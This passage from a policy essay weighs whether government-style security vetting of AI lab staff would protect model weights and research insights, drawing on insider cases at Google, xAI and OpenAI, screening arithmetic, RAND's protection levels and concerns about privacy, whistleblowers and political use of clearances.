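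Continuous vetting would produce alerts that someone has to review. The Performance Accountability Council reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. For 5,000 people, that would be around 57 a quarter, or 226 a year, if AI researchers trigger alerts at the same rate as other enrolled people. They are well paid, so they may have fewer debts, but they may also have more foreign contacts to investigate.

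The figure of 5,000 might also be too low. Other companies often own and maintain the machines that hold model weights, so cloud providers, data centre technicians and some suppliers would need vetting too. The SL5 draft would assign a sensitivity level to outside developers as well as to the lab's own staff. If these people doubled the total to 10,000, the simple estimate would rise to 7 per cent.

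Most of the labs' senior staff work within a few miles of each other around San Francisco, which would make vetting easier. DCSA could send a team there to do interviews in bulk, as its predecessor did at Los Alamos in 2018. Cases at Los Alamos averaged about 17 interviews, record searches and other items each. At that rate, vetting 5,000 lab employees would involve about 87,000 items, many of them in the same few office buildings.

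DCSA has enough capacity to vet AI lab staff if the cases arrive over a year or two and someone pays for them. It funds its investigations by charging the agencies that order them. AI labs aren't among its customers, so Congress would have to decide whether the labs or taxpayers should pay.

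## Whether vetting would protect model weights

DCSA could probably handle the extra cases, but that matters only if vetting lab staff would prevent thefts. The best public evidence comes from three cases involving engineers at Google, xAI and OpenAI. A jury has convicted one engineer, xAI has sued another, and the third is awaiting trial. There is no public evidence that any of them took model weights.

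### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal account, and he kept going for almost a year. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. An indictment from 2025 put the total at more than 1,000 files, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

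In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the ruling that the evidence was too weak to prove that Ding, while taking the files, knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stand, and the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

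An investigation in 2019 would probably have found little. Ding had lived in the United States since 2010, had worked for several Silicon Valley companies, and didn't start taking files for another three years.

Later, there was more for vetting to find. Prosecutors said that a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer within weeks of his first upload, and that he founded his own company in China the next year. They said he told Google about neither. A rule requiring staff to report outside work wouldn't have stopped him from lying, but it would have let Google dismiss him for the lie without having to prove a theft.

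The indictment also alleged that he worked from China between October 2022 and March 2023 while a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building, as HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies* reported. If so, the government's border records would have contradicted Google's badge records, and government help with vetting could have revealed the discrepancy. Google could also have checked where he was logging in from.

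Google noticed him because he transferred more files while in China, about 18 months after his first upload. Google had missed the earlier uploads partly because, according to the indictment, he pasted the material into a note-taking app and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok model. According to the San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), the company alleges that Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares back to it and accepted a job at OpenAI. It says that on the day the last of the money became available, he copied confidential documents from his work laptop to a personal system. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files and deleted his logs to hide what he had done, then resigned three days later. The company also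 says he admitted taking the material, verbally and in a handwritten document.

These are xAI's claims. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a separate suit against OpenAI because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). That ruling was about OpenAI's conduct, so it doesn't settle what Li did.

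If the allegations are true, it is hard to see what vetting would have found. Li had a doctorate from Stanford and a lot of money from xAI itself. Taking a job with an American competitor isn't a concern under any of the government's 13 guidelines. xAI already had the useful warning signs. A senior engineer had just cashed in his shares, and his laptop was sending files to a personal system. The company could have blocked such uploads for all staff without suspecting anyone.

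### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Gulf News' *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* sets out the case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. According to the criminal complaint, cameras filmed him near the room, which he had no permission to enter. Someone had also used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build and conceal recording equipment. On 5 October, security staff found a second device in his bag.

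Federal agents arrested Alfozan four days later, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

Officials at first described Alfozan's case as a national security matter. But in November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The judge granted bail and said there was "no spy story" for the moment. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, and trade secret material on his computer. Prosecutors also claim he uploaded some recordings to Dropbox and made transcripts with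 AI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

Vetting would have had more evidence to examine here than in the other two cases. Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* (2026) describes the filing, in which prosecutors say that Alfozan had at least two bank accounts in Saudi Arabia and was often in touch throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project there. A government-style questionnaire would have covered both. But Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026), citing CNBC, notes that the filing doesn't specify whether the royal told him to record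 anything. Many honest engineers from abroad have a bank account at home and a standing job offer there. Alfozan could also have left the contact off the form, and record checks don't cover WhatsApp messages.

His searches at work might have been a better warning. Prosecutors say he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. These searches, like Robert Hanssen's searches for his own name at the FBI, would have helped only if somebody was reviewing the logs.

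In all three cases, the main evidence came from the company's own buildings and computers. That doesn't prove vetting would have failed, since there is no sign that any of these companies vetted its engineers as thoroughly as the government vets people for a Top Secret clearance. A list of known thieves would also leave out anyone a lab had refused to hire.

### Six routes and three defences

Insiders cause harm for different reasons, so a defence that works against one kind of insider may do nothing against another. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each defence would help. Nobody has measured these effects at AI labs.

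| Route | Investigation at hiring | Continuous vetting | Limits on access and copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted before hiring | Some help against a poor cover story, little against a trained agent | Little, because nothing changes | Strong: a plant reaches only what the job requires |
| Recruited later | Almost none | Some, if money or travel leaves a record | Strong for files, weak for knowledge |
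| Coerced through relatives | Shows who might be vulnerable, but most of them are loyal | Little, because threats leave no record | Strong if nobody can act alone |
| Leaving for a rival | Almost none | Almost none | Strong for files, none for memory |
| Leaking on principle | Little | Little | Reduces how much one person can leak |
| Careless | Some, if there is a history of mishandling | Little | Strong: people can't lose a file they can't copy |

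Limits on access work against most of these routes because they don't depend on the person's motive. Vetting has to detect a motive or a weakness, and on several routes there is nothing to detect until late. For example, Ahmad Abouammo looked up users' data for Saudi officials while he was a manager at Twitter. Gizmodo's *Lawsuit Accuses Twitter of Helping Saudi Arabia Pursue Online Dissidents* reports that a jury convicted him. A background check would have helped only if something in his past had suggested he might misuse his access.

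Coercion is the route where the defences interact most. If copying the weights takes two people, threatening one engineer's parents achieves less. The engineer also needs someone to tell about the threat. If she expects to lose her access, and perhaps her career, for reporting that a foreign official has visited her mother, she has a reason to keep quiet. A vetting programme that treats every such report as a mark against the employee could therefore make coercion easier.

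### One insider among 1,000 staff

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, one of whom intends to steal from it. If it screens them with the error rates from the earlier example, it flags 80 per cent of betrayers and 5 per cent of honest people:

*expected number flagged = (0.80 × 1) + (0.05 × 999) = 50.75*

The lab would flag about 51 people, with an 80 per cent chance that the insider is among them. About one flag in 63 would be correct, compared with one in 626 when the government screened four million people.

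The same screen's flags are ten times as likely to be right here because the assumed base rate is ten times as high, at one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. A higher rate is plausible for a frontier lab. The cleared population includes millions of people whose secrets few foreign governments would pay much for, whereas a government that wants frontier AI technology has only a few thousand people worth recruiting. But nobody knows the true rate, and the screen would wrongly flag about 50 people even at a lab with no insider.

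The size of the group also matters, because a security team could look closely at 51 people in a few months, but the government could not do the same for 200,300.

The result depends heavily on the error rates, which are invented. The table shows what happens if they change.

| Assumption | People flagged | Chance the insider is flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier error rates | 51 | 80% | 1 in 63 |
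| The insider is a trained agent, and the screen catches only 20% of them | 50 | 20% | 1 in 251 |
| Foreign ties raise the false positive rate to 30% | About 300 | 80% | 1 in 376 |
| The lab acts only on people who fail two independent checks | 3 | 64% | 1 in 5 |

Both less favourable assumptions are realistic for AI labs. The governments most interested in frontier models can afford to train their agents to pass vetting. Many AI researchers come from abroad, so a screen that counts foreign relatives and foreign bank accounts against people would flag a large share of the staff, most of them for the same reason.

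The lab could also reduce the number of people who can copy the weights. If only 20 of the 1,000 can do it, an insider chosen at random has a 2 per cent chance of being one of them, compared with a 20 per cent chance of getting through the screen. The real benefit is smaller, because a competent intelligence service would try to recruit one of the 20 rather than choose at random. But the lab could vet 20 people far more carefully than 1,000.

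### The case that weights need little vetting

Model weights are unusually large for a secret. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up about a terabyte, which is too much for anyone to memorise, photograph or read out over the phone. If a lab kept the weights on a secure network and capped all outgoing traffic at, say, 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who used the entire allowance would need about 100 days to send out one copy. The lab can also keep weights off laptops, block removable drives and require a second person to approve any copying.

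If those controls work, a researcher can run experiments on the model without being able to take a copy out of the lab. Her trustworthiness then matters much less, and vetting her would add a little protection at considerable cost.

An administrator who can raise the traffic cap, approve an exception or switch off the logs can still defeat these controls, and a commercial model's weights are usually stored in several data centres with their own staff. A lab can't recall stolen weights, so even one failure may be irreversible. There is therefore a good case for vetting the people who could disable the safeguards, even if the case for vetting everyone who uses the model is poor.

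Vetting may also discourage foreign services from trying to use insiders. If a service knows that every custodian's finances and contacts are checked thoroughly, it has to find someone with a clean record or spend years preparing an agent. It may decide that breaking into the network from outside is easier. That would reduce the insider threat, but it wouldn't make the weights safer overall if the network was easy to break into.

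Vetting people also doesn't cover AI agents, which may have access to the same systems as the staff.

### Why research insights are different

A lab's other main secret is how it builds its models. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a better architecture, a way of cleaning training data and a trick for running a finished model more cheaply.

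The limits that protect a terabyte of weights don't stop researchers from sharing ideas in conversation. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to put into practice, but others fit into a few sentences. One researcher could explain the idea behind the transformer, the architecture of most modern language models, to another at a party.

Stolen weights and stolen insights are useful to different thieves. Weights give a thief a working model immediately, without any research, so a terrorist group would want them. A government with its own AI industry might prefer insights, because it has the chips, data and engineers needed to use them and could apply them to every model it trains afterwards. The three engineers' cases fit this pattern, since they all concern know-how or conversations. But companies may be better at noticing thefts of that kind, or thieves may have found the weights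 too hard to reach.

The RAND team consulted 20 experts in AI and security at a workshop in May 2025 about how to protect insights. They identified 44 methods of attack, six of which were not in RAND's earlier report on weights. The new ones include drawing information out of staff in conversation, exploiting what former employees know, and hiding recording devices in meeting rooms. The workshop took place more than a year before OpenAI found the device behind its television. The experts considered human intelligence operations, such as recruiting or manipulating staff, the highest-priority threat.

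Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection. Vetting starts at level 3, with background checks on new hires in sensitive jobs. At level 5, which is meant to withstand the most determined efforts of the most capable states, only people with government clearances or an equivalent could see the most sensitive insights.

This seems to support vetting, but the report relies more on compartments. At level 4, each group of secrets has its own encryption keys, so even a planted employee can reach only one group. The report calls this the primary structural defence against sophisticated insiders, and describes clearances as a more direct but imperfect one. Its levels also rest on the experts' judgement, and nobody has compared thefts at labs that did and didn't follow them.

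Vetting also does little to prevent some leaks of insights. Many of the people who give insights away are loyal employees who talk too freely at a conference or don't realise that what they know is secret. Others take years of experience with them when they move to a competitor, which no background check could or should stop. Still, vetting probably matters more for insights than for weights, mainly because the other ways of protecting insights are weaker.

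Compartments also have drawbacks, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different projects. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company had kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls, and that the repository doesn't contain model weights. To the extent that the five people are right, the company could have reduced its risk a great deal by dividing up the code, without vetting its staff.

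### Lost recruits

Strict vetting would drive some researchers away and exclude others. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open research culture partly to attract staff. At level 5 of the RAND framework, staff who handle the most sensitive insights couldn't work on them remotely, would need permission to travel to risky places, and might have to live on site. Foreign nationals would generally be barred from those insights. If roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, as the estimate cited earlier suggests, a lab that applied that ban widely would struggle to do research.

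A false positive in vetting can also reduce security, because the person rejected may take their skills to a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped to found what became NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the United States withdrew his clearance over alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and went on to lead its missile programme. His case is extreme, and the US government made it worse by preventing him from leaving for five years.

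The best reply is to vet few people. A lab that puts 20 custodians through a demanding process, and pays them for the trouble, can spare its other researchers most of it. Defence contractors and nuclear laboratories hire good scientists under strict rules, but they don't have to compete with several nearby employers that don't vet. A lab would therefore lose more people if it vetted alone than if its rivals did too. No good estimate exists of how many researchers would refuse vetting.

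### Privacy

Investigators collect facts about debts, illnesses and relationships, and continuous monitoring can collect more. At level 4 of the RAND framework, a lab would combine building entry records, travel, unusual meetings and the content of messages to look for signs of risk. Staff with access to the most sensitive insights would also have to report relationships that might expose them to pressure. A manager could misuse this information, and a foreign service could steal it, as hackers stole the government's vetting files in 2015.

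A lab can reduce the harm by monitoring how staff handle its secrets rather than how they live. Logs of who opened which files are less intrusive than questions about a marriage, and the company's own records would probably have been more useful than such questions in the cases of Ding, Li and Alfozan. If a lab needs personal information, it could have an outside body make the inquiries, report only what the lab needs for its decision, and delete the rest after a fixed period. Managers would then see less, but the outside body would itself become a target.

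### Dissenters and whistleblowers

Someone who leaks on principle may look much like someone who reports wrongdoing, since both are often unhappy with their employer and may copy documents as proof. In the government's models of insider risk, a grievance at work is a warning sign, so a lab that adopted these models could end up watching its critics most closely.

In 2023 OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo warning that China could infiltrate the company, and shared it with some board members. OpenAI dismissed him the next year, alleging that he had leaked information. He has said the memo was a major reason for his dismissal, which the company denies. Under either account, a vetting officer could have judged him to be a security risk or one of the few people taking security seriously.

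Supporters of vetting can reply that a lab is safer when staff have a legitimate way to raise concerns, because they then have less reason to leak documents to journalists. The RAND framework introduces protection for people who report security problems at level 2, before it introduces any screening of new hires. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. These safeguards would be more convincing if the people who handled complaints had no say over clearances, and if a lab had to justify to someone outside the company any loss of access that followed a complaint.

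### Government power over private staff

If labs depended on government clearances, the government could decide who works on their most important projects. Events in 2025 make this a practical concern. In January, President Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former officials, most of whom had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia was behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. In March, he revoked the clearances of several political opponents and of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented a whistleblower in the events that led to Trump's first impeachment. He also ordered agencies to suspend clearances at several law firms.

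The closest parallel to an AI lab is SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, one of its executives, who had said as a federal official that the 2020 election was secure. The same order suspended the clearances of other people at the company pending a review. Krebs resigned a week later. The White House said he had abused his government post to suppress conservative views, and his defenders called the order retaliation.

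The administration argues that access to secrets is a privilege that the president may withdraw, while its critics say he was punishing speech. These decisions didn't come from ordinary adjudicators applying the 13 guidelines, and they affected a tiny share of clearance holders. They are therefore weak evidence that routine vetting is political, but they are good evidence that a president can use clearances to pressure a private company.

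The courts have provided some protection. Federal judges ruled for the four law firms that sued, and another judge ruled for Zaid. But a case can take months or years, and the *Egan* decision makes it hard to challenge the reasons for an ordinary clearance refusal. If a lab's chief security engineer lost access overnight, the lab would have to replace her long before a court ruled.

Vetting at nuclear power plants reduces this danger because the government supplies criminal records and the company decides whom to admit. Congress could divide the roles the same way for labs, bar decisions based on political views, and stop officials from suspending a whole company's staff because of one person. Agencies could still withhold records from a lab they disliked, but the lab could keep employing its engineers.
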